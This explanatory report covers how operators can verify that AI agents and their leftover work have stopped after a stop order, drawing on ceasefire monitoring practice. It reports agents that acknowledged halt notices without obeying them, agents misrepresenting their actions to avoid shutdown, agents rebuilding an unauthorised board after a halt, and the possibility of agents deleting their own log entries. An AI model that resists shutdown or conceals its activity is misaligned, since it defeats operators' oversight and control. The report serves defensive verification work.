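# Verifying that AI agents have stopped after a stop order

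## What a stop order asks for and what would prove it was obeyed

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. Companies run agents in groups, sometimes hundreds at a time. The operator is the person or organisation that runs them. A stop order is an instruction from the operator to stop named agents and all the work they started. An operator may issue one because an agent has behaved unexpectedly, because somebody has found a mistake in the task, or because the work has to wait for some unrelated reason. The operator then needs to verify that the agents and their work have stopped, which takes some effort because an agent is several programs on several machines, often belonging to different firms, and halting one program does not halt the others.

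### The parts of an agent

A language model only produces text, and a program called the harness turns that text into actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. Running the model to produce a reply is called inference. Every pass through the loop needs inference, so an agent without it cannot choose a new action, but the harness may still be carrying out an action from an earlier reply.

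The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, uses email to show the boundary between a model's output and its effect. A model can output a request to send an email, but the email leaves only when the program that holds the mail account sends it. To do so, the program needs a credential, which is a key, token or account that lets it use another system. If the operator revokes the credential, the program can't send the email, whatever the model outputs.

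Agents can also start other agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, notes that some systems create subagents on their own to do part of a job. An agent can also create a scheduled task with a single command. The task is an entry on a computer or cloud service that names a program and a time to run it. The scheduler, which is ordinary system software, starts the program at that time whether or not the agent still exists.

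Suppose a company is using AI agents to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. It keeps a register of its agents, the work they started and the access they hold. The register lists 400 agents, each of which cleans up a batch of records and writes it to the new database. Some have started subagents to resolve duplicate entries. The agents have also set up jobs that run at 2 a.m. every night to copy across the day's changes and follow up on unfinished requests. They hold credentials for three outside services: an address checker, a service that emails customers, and a payment processor that issues refunds when an old record shows an overcharge. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer notices that the agents have been merging the records of different customers who share a name, and the company orders all 400 agents to stop.

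### Three things that "stopped" can mean

The weakest claim the company could make is that the model produces no more output for these agents. A stronger claim is that nothing the agents started is still active, including programs, subagents and requests that other systems have already accepted. The strongest claim adds that nothing can restart. An operator who can show all three has achieved a stand-down. Leftover work is anything an agent started that can run or restart after the agent has stopped.

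A single refund shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. At 4.59 p.m. one of the agents sends the payment processor an instruction to refund a customer £180. At 5 p.m. the company cuts off inference, and the model's output ends at once. The processor still has the instruction and pays the refund at 11 p.m. with the rest of the day's batch, six hours after any agent last ran. Its confirmation goes to an agent that no longer exists, so it never reaches the company's records. At 2 a.m. a nightly job, which needs no model to resend unconfirmed refunds, pays the customer a second time. An opinion piece on AI kill switches in Gulf News uses a similar example and concludes that the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop.

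*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a harder case. The operator correctly observes that the cancellation request succeeded, the token was revoked and the local process exited. But before the stop, a queue (a waiting list of jobs for other machines) had accepted a message that a remote worker can still act on. Zhu and Wang ran cases of this kind as scripted tests. The late action went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone. It also went through in a run where they withdrew the agent's authority at its source but placed no barrier at the service that would carry out the action. With that barrier in place, the service refused the action. These few runs, which involved no real outside provider, show that the gap exists and where an operator could close it, but not how often it occurs in practice.

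Activity can resume after an agent has been stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points to saved instructions, shared memory and altered configurations, any of which can affect other agents after the original run has ended. The stop can even trigger a new task, if a program is set to start one when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in July 2026, in which newly started agents rebuilt an unauthorised message board within two days of a halt.

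A stop order cannot undo external effects that have already happened, such as a payment that has reached the customer's account or records that have been merged. The company can ask for the money back or restore the records from a backup, but those are new actions that somebody has to decide to take. Zhu and Wang therefore leave rollback outside the property they try to certify. Their certificate covers what can still happen after the stop and includes a full account of the effects that got through just before it.

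Legislation gives an operator little help in choosing between these meanings. The EU AI Act requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping. An operator who wants the strong meaning therefore has to write it into the order.

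### From receiving an order to proof of obedience

An agent receives a stop order when the order reaches its model or its harness. It acknowledges the order by outputting a statement that it has received or obeyed it, and obeys by taking no further action on the work. Someone other than the agent must verify the stop by checking that the required steps have taken place.

Any of these can occur without the next. An acknowledgement is only more text from the model, and the harness can go straight on to the next command. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes tests in which two older OpenAI models acknowledged a halt notice in all 20 runs and obeyed it in none, though a Google model on the same equipment usually stopped. An agent can also stop without sending an acknowledgement, as happens when the company kills its process outright. So if 390 of 400 agents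 acknowledge the order, some or all of those 390 may still be running, and the other ten may have stopped.

Ceasefire practice makes a useful distinction between monitoring and verification. *Enabling Peace* (Kemp, 2026) describes monitoring as observing, by eye or by technical means, whether the parties comply with an agreement, and gathering information about their compliance. Verification usually means checking whether a party has carried out specific agreed tasks, such as moving its heavy weapons back. In the company's case, watching a dashboard for signs of activity is monitoring, and confirming that the 2 a.m. job is no longer on the schedule is verification.

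In Lu's design, an independent verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that the agents no longer have access. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the stop can reach the verifier's criteria or records. Excluding the shutdown software matters because it may have a fault, and its own success message would then repeat the error. A pass covers only the conditions that the verifier checked. If it checked the company's servers but not the payment processor's pending refunds, the £180 would be paid out even though the check had passed.

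Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the work has stopped, the work has not stopped, or the evidence cannot settle it. They do not count an unsettled case as stopped just because time has passed. Suppose the company finds good evidence of a halt for 397 agents, sees two processes still running, and gets no answer from the machine hosting the last agent. The last agent stays unsettled until someone reaches the machine or finds other evidence about it, even though a machine that does not answer is probably off.

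### Why "every agent" is a hard standard

Suppose that each of the 400 agents stops with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stop is then

0.999^400 ≈ 0.67.

If each of the company's 400 agents stops 999 times in 1,000, at least one will still be running after about one stop order in three. If those agents had started another 200 subagents that were equally reliable, the probability that all 600 would stop would fall to about 0.55. For a 99% chance that all 400 stop, each agent could fail no more than about once in 40,000 orders.

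The 0.67 figure assumes that agents fail independently, but agents that share a harness also share its bugs. If the only possible failure were a shared fault that kept every agent from stopping on one occasion in 1,000, the probability that all 400 stop would be 0.999, but in the remaining cases none would stop. An operator cannot tell from a single agent's reliability figure whether failures are independent or shared.

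Spot checks can easily miss an agent that is still running. If one agent out of 400 is still running and the company inspects 40 at random, it has a one in ten chance of finding that agent. A sample can give a fair estimate of how many agents have stopped, but the stop order requires all of them to stop. One agent with a working payment credential can do a good deal of harm on its own.

### Four causes of false silence

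After a stop order, the company's screens may well show no agent activity. A completed stop would explain this, but so would at least four other things.

The most mundane reason an agent keeps acting after a stop order is an ordinary software fault. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. Developers would reasonably expect that once a framework has paused, cancelled or timed out a run, no further action from that run takes effect. None of the six fully met that expectation. In some cases a tool's action took effect after the framework had already reported the cancellation. This can happen when a tool runs in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs independently. Cancelling the run ends the wait for the thread, but the thread still finishes its task. No AI model took part in these tests, so neither disobedience nor misunderstanding can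 explain the results. Khan designed the tests to show that the faults exist, and measured their frequency separately. Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to a harness Joshi had built and found that 14 items did not hold, including the one on stopping.

An agent can also seem silent because its activity was never recorded. A dashboard can display only the activity that reaches it, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may start subagents or pass work down long chains in ways that operators cannot always see. Tools may also act outside the range of the monitoring system. Joshi describes a case in which the harness discards a half-finished reply from the model, but a command from that reply has already started and keeps running under an identifier that the model never received. If one of the company's subagents is missing from the register, the company can confirm that all 400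 registered agents have halted while that subagent continues merging customer records.

Delayed work can make an agent look stopped even when the records are complete and the software functions as designed. For example, at six o'clock on Friday evening nothing may be running, and the logs correctly show this, but a nightly job is due to start eight hours later. A check at six that looked only at running processes would pass.

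The remaining cause is deliberate concealment. The Australian Signals Directorate lists an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid shutdown among the deceptive behaviours that AI systems have shown. It is hard to judge how much weight to give this. Perez, reviewing the laboratory studies of models that resist or deceive their overseers, notes that the scenarios are artificial, that the models often suspect they are being tested, and that nobody has measured how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Software faults and forgotten schedules are surely more likely in any given case, but the possibility of concealment still changes what the company can accept as evidence. An accidental fault usually leaves a trace in some log that a patient engineer can find. If the agents could write to that log, an empty log would be equally consistent with agents that had stopped and agents that had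 deleted their own entries.

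## How ceasefire missions check that forces have stopped, and what they miss

Ceasefire monitors have long dealt with parties that hide weapons, block inspections and damage monitoring equipment. Some ceasefires have a mission, a team that checks whether the forces are keeping to the terms. But about 70% of ceasefires have no agreement on monitoring or verification, according to an estimate cited in Grand-Clément's *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute.

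Parties that accept checks usually begin by agreeing on what counts as a violation and declaring their positions and weapons. They then move their forces apart or gather them in camps. Inspectors record what is there, and patrols and sensors watch for changes. After an incident, investigators try to find out what happened and who was responsible, and a commission with members from both sides decides how to respond.

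The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental body that includes both Russia and Ukraine, ran a Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. It was the world's largest dedicated ceasefire monitoring operation by a third party, according to *Ceasefire monitoring under fire* (Verjee, 2022). The mission had problems at nearly every stage of this procedure and recorded many of them in its public daily reports.

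### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Ceasefires have no universal definition, so the parties to each conflict write their own. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) gives examples of how these definitions vary. In Burundi in 2006, the government and a rebel movement agreed that a ceasefire meant an end to torture, summary executions and the use of children, among other things. In Liberia in 1993, the parties also banned propaganda that incited hostilities. Grand-Clément reviewed more than 60 agreements from 2000 to 2021 and sorted the activities that missions commonly check into nine areas, including troop movements, the release of prisoners and hate speech. A drone can photograph a tank on a road, but it is unlikely to show that a local commander has recruited three more fighters.

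Whether an act is a violation can also depend on where it happens. In Western Sahara, a 1991 military agreement bars armed forces from a strip 5 km wide beside a sand wall. In a restricted area 30 km wide, it bars them from firing weapons or moving troops. Farther out, they may continue most routine military activity. An observer who sees troops moving therefore needs an accurate map to tell whether they are violating the agreement.

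France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine negotiated the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015 to stop the fighting between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists in the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) points out that the agreements gave monitors no definition of the line of contact between the forces or of a ceasefire violation. *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) adds that the second agreement called for both sides to withdraw heavy weapons a set distance but gave no coordinates for the lines from which to measure it. The vagueness served a purpose, because the parties might not have reached an agreement without it, but it later let each side claim to be following its own reading of the text.

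A definition can also be too strict to use. Kemp considers it unworkable for a mission to report every burst of small-arms fire along a front more than 1,000 km long. The parties therefore need to agree on a threshold as well as a list of forbidden acts.

### Declaring and separating the forces

The parties next have to tell somebody where their forces are and what weapons they hold. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs warns that they are generally reluctant to do so. If the ceasefire fails, the other side could use an accurate list of positions to choose targets. The department suggests that mediators discuss the criteria for moving forces first and actual positions later. Reciprocity can also help. In Nepal in 2006–2007, the government agreed to lock away as many weapons as the Maoist rebels did, even though its army still had borders to guard.

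Separation can mean freezing forces where they stand, pulling them back from the front or assembling them at agreed sites. Assembly is the easiest to inspect, because inspectors can count the people and weapons at each site and compare the totals with the declaration. It also leaves the fighters exposed to attack. When Colombia's FARC guerrillas gathered in special zones before giving up their weapons, the agreement barred military aircraft from flying lower than 1.5 km above the zones.

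An agreement to move forces needs a route, a timetable and a way for the two sides to contact each other, because a column of vehicles heading to a depot looks much like one heading to an attack. A pullback leaves territory with no one in charge of security, and other armed groups may move in. Monitors may then record violence by groups that never signed the agreement.

### Inspecting weapons against a declaration

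An inspector who counts 20 guns at a depot cannot tell whether any are missing without a baseline, an earlier record of how many the party had. The OSCE mission struggled to get one. In Interfax-Ukraine's report *OSCE mission unable to confirm full arms pullback in Donbas*, the mission's spokesman said that observers had seen heavy weapons moving but could not confirm a complete withdrawal. He asked the parties what weapons they had, which routes they would use and where they would store the weapons.

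On 16 October 2015 the mission formally requested inventories and storage locations. More than five weeks later neither the Ukrainian military nor the separatists had supplied them, according to UNIAN's *OSCE waiting for arms inventories from Ukraine and self-proclaimed republics* (2015). The information was still incomplete on 6 January 2016. In the meantime the monitors revisited known sites and compared what they saw with their own notes from previous visits.

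According to the OSCE's daily report for 6 January 2016, monitors found six anti-tank guns missing from permanent storage sites on the Ukrainian side. In separatist-held parts of Luhansk region, they saw 14 tanks at two training areas, outside any storage site. From these checks, the monitors could tell that the guns were missing, but not where they had gone or whether anybody was firing them.

UNIAN's *OSCE says withdrawn militant weapons missing from storage, spots Ukrainian weapons moving* describes another occasion, when monitors returned to six separatist holding areas. At three, every weapon they had recorded before was still there, and at two, all the recorded weapons were gone. At the sixth, the number and type matched, but separatists would not let the monitors read the serial numbers. Without serial numbers, a matching count is weak evidence, since a party could send a working gun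 to the front and replace it with a broken one of the same model. OSCE monitors also reported that they could not enter a holding area in government-controlled territory.

The problem lasted for years. Ukrinform's *OSCE observes almost 200 weapons outside designated storage areas in occupied Donbas* (2020) reported that in October 2020 the mission saw 193 weapons outside designated storage in separatist-held areas, all at training grounds.

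Better equipment would help inspectors monitor weapons that a party has placed in storage. Grand-Clément describes radio tags that let an inspector read a whole inventory at once. Kemp proposes alarms around the perimeter of a storage site, and the European Leadership Network's *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (2025) describes inexpensive fibre-optic cable that could detect footsteps, vehicles or tampering nearby. None of these devices would reveal a weapon that the party never declared.

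El Salvador is a well-documented case of undeclared weapons. The FMLN, a coalition of five guerrilla groups, fought the government until the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992. Its fighters assembled at agreed locations, and the FMLN gave UN observers an inventory of its arms. Its last fighters demobilised in December 1992, and the two sides celebrated the formal end of the war. On 23 May 1993, an explosion at a car repair workshop in Managua, Nicaragua, exposed a large store of weapons belonging to one of the five groups.

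UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council that this was the most serious violation of the peace agreement so far. The FMLN then disclosed more caches, and by August 1993 UN observers had verified 114 of them in El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua. The caches held surface-to-air missiles as well as rifles and explosives. The observers could check the weapons that fighters brought to the assembly points against a list, but they could not see weapons the FMLN had left off it, some of which were in countries where they did not carry out inspections. An accident exposed the first cache, and the FMLN revealed most of the others. Although the disarmament was incomplete, the FMLN's demobilised fighters had stopped fighting. The war did not resume, and the FMLN stood in the 1994 elections.

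In Northern Ireland, inspectors could check an armed group's disarmament against estimates from outside the group. The Independent International Commission on Decommissioning, led by the retired Canadian general John de Chastelain, reported on 26 September 2005 that it had watched the Irish Republican Army (IRA) put very large quantities of arms beyond use. Commission members had made their own inventory of these arms, found it consistent with estimates from the British and Irish security forces, and concluded that they had seen the IRA's whole arsenal.

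Two clergymen, the Catholic priest Alec Reid and the Methodist minister Harold Good, also watched and publicly vouched for what they saw. They could confirm that the commission had counted the weapons and that the IRA had given them up, but they had no independent way of knowing how many weapons there had been at the start. There were no photographs and the commission did not publish its inventory, so the public saw even less. Ian Paisley, the leader of the largest unionist party, objected to this secrecy.

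De Chastelain's commission based its conclusion on the security forces' estimates, and because estimates are imprecise, a group could keep some weapons and still appear to match them. Early in 2006 a separate body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, said it had received reports that the IRA had not handed everything over. De Chastelain's commission asked the Irish police, who said their sources had produced no intelligence of retained weapons. Some doubt remained, but this was a stronger check than comparing a group's weapons with its own list, because the IRA would have had to deceive two security services as well as the inspectors.

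### Patrols and sensors

A mission has to keep watching after the forces have moved and inspectors have recorded the weapons. According to Charap and colleagues, the OSCE mission had 600 deployed monitors for 15,000 square kilometres, or one for every 25 square kilometres, and not all of them could be on patrol at once. The mission did not patrol at night, and after a mine killed a medic on patrol in 2017, it restricted its vehicles to paved roads.

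Anyone who wanted to avoid the patrols knew when and where there would be none. The mission filled some of the gaps with more than 50 short- and mid-range drones, several long-range drones, 24 fixed cameras, some acoustic sensors and satellite images. By 2021 these systems were recording most of the violations, mainly at night, according to Global Observatory (2021). The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine* emphasises that drones also let the monitors see places that the parties or minefields kept them out of.

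Each device has its own blind spots, which Grand-Clément sets out in some detail:

- A fixed camera covers a single field of view, and fog or foliage can obscure it. The mission put its cameras at places where fighting was common.
- A small drone with rotors may stay up for only 20 or 30 minutes. Long-range drones fly for much longer but often need specialist crews.
- An imaging satellite passes over an area at the same time each day, so a commander who knows the timetable can hide vehicles beforehand. Cloud also blocks the view of an ordinary optical satellite.
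- An acoustic sensor can help to locate artillery, but it picks up every other sound too, so somebody has to analyse the recordings. It also needs constant power and is easy to remove. The OSCE mission made only limited use of them.

Newer sensors have a longer range. Prototypes that detect infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, can pick up explosions 25 to 40 km away, though they do not work in severe cold. Combining different sensors can make up for some of the weaknesses of each. For example, an acoustic sensor might detect an explosion behind a hill, and a drone could then look for the crater.

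Grand-Clément concludes that technology has so far suited monitoring better than verification. A photograph of a tank in a forbidden area is good evidence of a violation, but one of an empty field is little evidence that a party has withdrawn all its tanks.

Remote monitoring has worked better over small areas. In 2005 the UN cut its force in Cyprus from 1,224 people to 860. To compensate, it put six cameras in the buffer zone in central Nicosia, at the points where violations had been most common. Staff in an operations centre could send a patrol when they saw a violation. The conflict line in Ukraine covers a much larger area. Charap and colleagues calculate that, at the staffing ratios of past peacekeeping missions, the 2025 line would need about 330,000 peacekeepers.

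The people being monitored can also interfere with the sensors. According to Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, the OSCE mission lost three long-range drones to gunfire, missiles or jamming between October 2018 and April 2019, which reduced its ability to operate. At a mine near Donetsk, OSCE monitors found that somebody had cut the power and network cables to one of their cameras. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM’s freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021) describes a fairly ordinary fortnight, ending on 7 February 2021, in which the mission's drones came under small-arms fire four times and met probable jamming 33 times. The jamming occurred on both sides of the line.

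### What the daily counts showed

The mission recorded more than 1.5 million ceasefire violations from 2016 to 2021, an average of nearly 700 a day, but the daily figures varied so much that the average is not very informative. Four of the OSCE's daily reports, the first dated 7 February 2022, cover part of the three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February.

| Period ending on the evening of | Violations, Donetsk region | Violations, Luhansk region | Explosions, both regions |
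|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2022 (two days) | 416 | 35 | 39 |
| 11 February 2022 | 114 | 258 | 98 |
| 15 February 2022 | 24 | 129 | 76 |
| 21 February 2022 | 703 | 1,224 | 1,481 |

The OSCE counted 153 ceasefire violations in its report of 16 February 2022 and 1,927 in its report of 22 February. The rise looks like a clear warning in hindsight, but it would have been harder to interpret at the time because the counts already varied widely. Donetsk region alone had 738 violations on 10 February and only 24 on 15 February, so a quiet day was poor evidence that either side had stopped.

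The type of violation may have been more informative than the number. Explosions made up about a quarter of violations in the period ending 11 February, half in the period ending 15 February and more than three-quarters in the period ending 21 February. The rest were mostly smaller events such as bursts of gunfire. A rising share of explosions suggests the use of heavier weapons, although four reports are too few to show a trend.

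Training also inflated the counts. The OSCE's report of 12 February 2022 listed 258 violations in Luhansk region, but monitors judged that 242 of them came from live-fire exercises, nearly all inside the security zone, which left only 16 that might have been fighting. An exercise in that zone may well break the rules, but the total of 258 greatly overstates the amount of combat. In the fortnight to 7 February 2021, 464 of the 1,697 violations occurred on a single day in January, and most of those also came from an exercise.

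A count also depends on how much the monitors can see and hear. During the surge of 21 February, the mission's drones again experienced probable jamming, and earlier that month the mission had lost two small drones to signal interference. The monitors may have had a poorer view when there was more to record. Jamming was also common in quieter periods, so the reports do not establish that either side increased it to hide the fighting. Still, the true number of violations could have been higher than 1,927, and a fall in the count after the loss of a drone would be hard to interpret.

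### Investigating incidents and naming who was responsible

The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs describes verification and investigation as separate steps. Verification establishes whether an incident took place and whether it broke the agreement. If it did, and the agreement allows for an inquiry, investigators with technical or forensic skills try to find out who was responsible. They work confidentially and need safe access to the site. An oversight body then reviews their findings and assigns blame for any violation they have proved.

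Monitors from the OSCE mission visited damaged houses, spoke to residents and looked for fresh craters. They published what they had seen but didn't say who had broken the ceasefire, and this omission was the most common criticism of the mission. Kemp explains that each side could therefore pick out the entries that made the other look bad, or use the reports to question the monitors' objectivity. Verjee lists the inability to attribute responsibility as one of the mission's limitations, along with differing interpretations of the mandate.

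The monitors showed restraint mainly because they had no authority to assign blame. The OSCE set up the mission in March 2014, before the Minsk agreements. It takes decisions by consensus, so any participating state, including Russia, could block a stronger mandate. Russia denied any direct part in the war, and the agreements did not list it as a party to the conflict. A monitor who attributed shelling to Russian forces would have contradicted the agreements that the ceasefire was based on.

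The evidence would often have been too weak in any case. A sensor may show roughly where a shell landed or where a gun fired, but not who gave the order. Near the contact line, a small location error could put a gun on the wrong side, and the resulting false accusation might lead to retaliation. Unarmed monitors also relied on both sides to let them through checkpoints. Kemp notes that the parties can easily come to see monitoring as intelligence gathering, which would give them a reason to refuse.

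The monitors did sometimes name the side responsible. The daily report for 6 January 2016 stated that armed members of the "Donetsk People's Republic", one of the two separatist bodies, had stopped a patrol, and that the missing anti-tank guns came from Ukrainian storage. In those cases a monitor had met the people responsible or knew who controlled the site. It was much harder to be sure who had fired a shell from several kilometres away in the dark.

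Friedrich and Mackiewicz report a view that the mission's greatest achievement was to stay in place as long as it did. This is a fair defence of the monitors' caution, but it leaves open who should have judged the incidents they recorded, and the Minsk agreements did not give that job to anyone else.

### A commission that acts on the findings

A joint commission usually checks that both sides are keeping to a ceasefire. In the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' model, a main committee supervises regional committees, which rely on local monitoring teams. Officers from both sides sit on the committees, sometimes with a third party. They settle what they can locally and pass only the harder disputes up. If a patrol strays over a line, for example, the two local commanders can resolve it within the hour, before the other side shoots.

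Most agreements require the members to decide by consensus or by majority vote. Consensus gives both sides a stake in the result, but it also lets a party that committed a violation block a finding against it. A third party with a deciding vote can break the deadlock if both sides trust it. Some parties prefer to exclude outsiders. Myanmar's 2015 ceasefire set up a committee of the army, ethnic armed groups and civil society, with no role for international bodies.

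Russian and Ukrainian officers were supposed to coordinate through a joint centre in Ukraine, but it never had a clear mandate, and the Russian officers left in 2017. A separate contact group, which included Russia, Ukraine and the OSCE, received the mission's reports but had no procedure for acting on them. One official told Charap and colleagues that the group's meetings often had no clear agenda or minutes, and that members argued about what had happened at the previous meeting.

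Charap and colleagues recommend that a future agreement set consequences for violations. It could hold individual soldiers or their commanders responsible, trigger sanctions, or allow the other side to take a military step that the agreement would otherwise forbid. The last option is risky when the facts are disputed, because a party could make a false accusation to gain that permission.

### Whether monitoring changes behaviour or only records it

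Ceasefires with a commitment to monitoring are significantly more durable than others, according to *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021, cited by Grand-Clément). The comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the monitors. Parties that mean to keep a ceasefire have less to lose by letting observers in, so these ceasefires might have lasted longer even without monitors.

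Charap and colleagues explain how monitoring could have an effect of its own. A party that expects the monitors to catch it has less reason to cheat. It also has less reason to fear that the other side is cheating unseen, and good evidence that a shot was accidental may prevent a reprisal. The first part of this argument can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose a commander would gain *G* from a violation, the monitors would detect it with probability *p*, and detection would lead to a cost *C*. The violation is worth committing if

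*G* > *pC*.

Better sensors raise *p*, but if *C* is close to zero, *pC* stays close to zero even when the monitors detect everything. This was roughly the situation in Ukraine, where the mission documented many violations and the parties suffered few consequences. A former member of the mission's leadership told Friedrich and Mackiewicz that the concept of a ceasefire is meaningless once violations become the norm.

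Yet the parties acted as if the monitoring mattered. They shot at the drones and jammed them, and someone cut a camera's cables. Kemp suggests that they attacked the equipment because they did not want the world to see what they were doing. If so, publicity did them some harm, and monitoring may have changed where and when they fought even though it did not stop them.

Verjee's later research raises the possibility that monitoring can cause violations. As Kemp summarises it, armed parties may expect fewer consequences from attacking a drone than from obstructing a human patrol, and may use such attacks to test how the monitors will react. Remote sensors can also give a party an excuse to refuse responsibility for any violation that only a person witnessed. Verjee and Valerie Sticher have also described how the presence of human monitors can provoke violations, apparently as a message to the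 third party.

These findings make violation counts harder to use as a measure of success. If a mission doubles its drone flights and the count goes up, the mission may have detected violations it used to miss, or the parties may have committed new ones by shooting at the additional drones. According to Swissinfo, Verjee and Sticher still expect clear terms and credible monitoring to improve compliance, as long as the arrangements fit the political situation. The UN department is more guarded, and describes monitoring and verification as "enablers, at best" of a ceasefire that depends on the parties' willingness to keep it.

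## Listing everything that has to stop

To confirm that every agent has stopped, the company needs a list of the agents it had, so that it can check each one for evidence that it has halted. Without a list, it can only look for activity, and if it finds none, it can't tell how many places it failed to check. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) found near-universal agreement among practitioners that an organisation needs an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

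The list also needs a cut-off time. A list that was complete at 5:00 p.m. may be missing several new subagents by 5:05. The company has to block new launches while it compiles the list, then add any agent that started before the block took effect.

### What an entry has to contain

The practitioners wanted an inventory mainly so that they could explain what their agents do. Stopping the agents takes more detail. An entry for one of the company's 400 agents might look like this:

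| Field | Example | Use after a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | migration-212, started Thursday 9.05 a.m. | Telling it apart from 399 agents running the same software |
| Owner | Head of data engineering | Finding someone who knows what the agent was doing |
| Started by | An engineer, using the migration launcher | Finding other agents from the same source |
| Host | Server 14 | Looking for processes that are still running |
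| Credentials | Database write key, refund token | Revoking its access |
| Delegated tasks | Two subagents, one nightly job | Finding leftover work |
| Outside services | Address checker, payment processor | Asking about requests they have already accepted |

The identifier in the top row has to refer to a single running copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual agents and subagents, not just types of agent. If all 400 were named "migration agent", a log entry that "migration agent" had exited could refer to any of them.

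Credentials are easy to leave out of the list. Drawing on work with Amazon's cloud customers, Saul (2026) warns in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* that AI systems create accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in incident responders' inventories. Saul recommends giving each credential a human owner, recording which part of the business depends on it, and testing the plan for revoking it. For example, the engineer who revokes migration-212's refund token at 5 p.m. should know whether the company's customer service desk uses it too.

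*Who Can Say No?* (2026) would add a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. Expiry dates would also help keep the register accurate, because owners would have to confirm from time to time that they still needed each agent.

### Tracing subagents

If every entry in the register names its parent, meaning the agent or person that started it, the company can use the register to trace subagents. It looks up every entry that lists migration-212 as its parent, then every entry that lists one of those as its parent, and repeats this until it finds no more. In Lu's design for stopping AI evaluations, the shutdown software finds related work using similar records, which the agents cannot alter. Lu notes that gaps in the records make it harder to stop only the affected work. If the company can't tell which subagents belong to the migration, it may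 have to stop unrelated ones too.

The harness should write the entry before the subagent starts. If it starts the subagent first and crashes before writing the entry, the subagent will run with no record of its parent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents not delegate work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

An operating system also records which program started which, but this is a poor substitute because the link can be lost when an intermediate program exits. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, describe testing a tool that scans Windows computers for unapproved agents. An AI coding agent was running their tests, and the scanner correctly attributed a helper program from one test to that agent. To prevent this attribution, they started each test through a short-lived launcher. Once the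 launcher had exited, the test program had no living ancestor. An agent that starts a subagent through a short script breaks the link in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

The trace also breaks when an agent starts work through an outside service. Suppose migration-212 asks the email service to write to customers whose records have changed. The service passes the job to its own AI agent, which starts three subagents. The company's log shows one request and a reply accepting it. The four agents run on the service's machines, under names the company has never seen. The company can trace the work further only if the service gives it a job number and will report on, or cancel, everything under that number.

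Operators would have to negotiate this in advance. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, discussed how suppliers may control the technical records needed after an incident. They called for contracts that include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals, in which only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's path from the original instruction through tools and other software to the outcome. The survey came from a company that sells security products for agents, so the figure is a rough guide at best.

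### Ways of building the list

**Registration at launch.** The simplest method is to make the software that launches agents add each one to the register. The entry can include the agent's owner, parent and purpose, which are hard to reconstruct later. But an engineer who starts an agent from a personal script bypasses the launcher. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends that systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the register. An unregistered agent could still run, but it could not use any system that enforced the rule. The directorate also recommends periodically comparing the register with the live agents, which would reveal entries for agents that finished long ago.

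**Inference billing.** Model providers record usage so they can charge for it, so an active agent that uses a paid model should leave a billing record even if nobody registered it. The company can count agents this way only if each has its own key or label, because ten agents sharing a key may appear as a single customer. Billing records also omit agents that were idle during the period and agents whose inference somebody else pays for. For example, an employee may have used a personal account, and a service with built-in agents usually buys its own inference. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent can also use a model running on the same computer, which produces no outside traffic and no bill.

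Monitoring records can also reveal AI systems missing from the register. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly collects records of AI activity and checks the name of each source against the register. When it finds an unknown source, it creates an entry marked for review and prompts an administrator to assign an owner. The program can find only systems that already send records to the monitoring service.

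An investigator may see an agent act without knowing who runs it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such an agent through the company that hosts its model, using recognisable markers called canaries. The trace leads to the session and account behind the agent, even if nobody has registered the agent. This helps identify an agent that has already attracted attention, but it would not produce a list of agents that nobody has noticed.

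An organisation's identity system manages accounts and what each may use. Searching it for agents works well if every agent has its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends also giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates, so that other systems can check which agent is making a request. Even then, the identity system would not show how many programs hold a copy of the same key.

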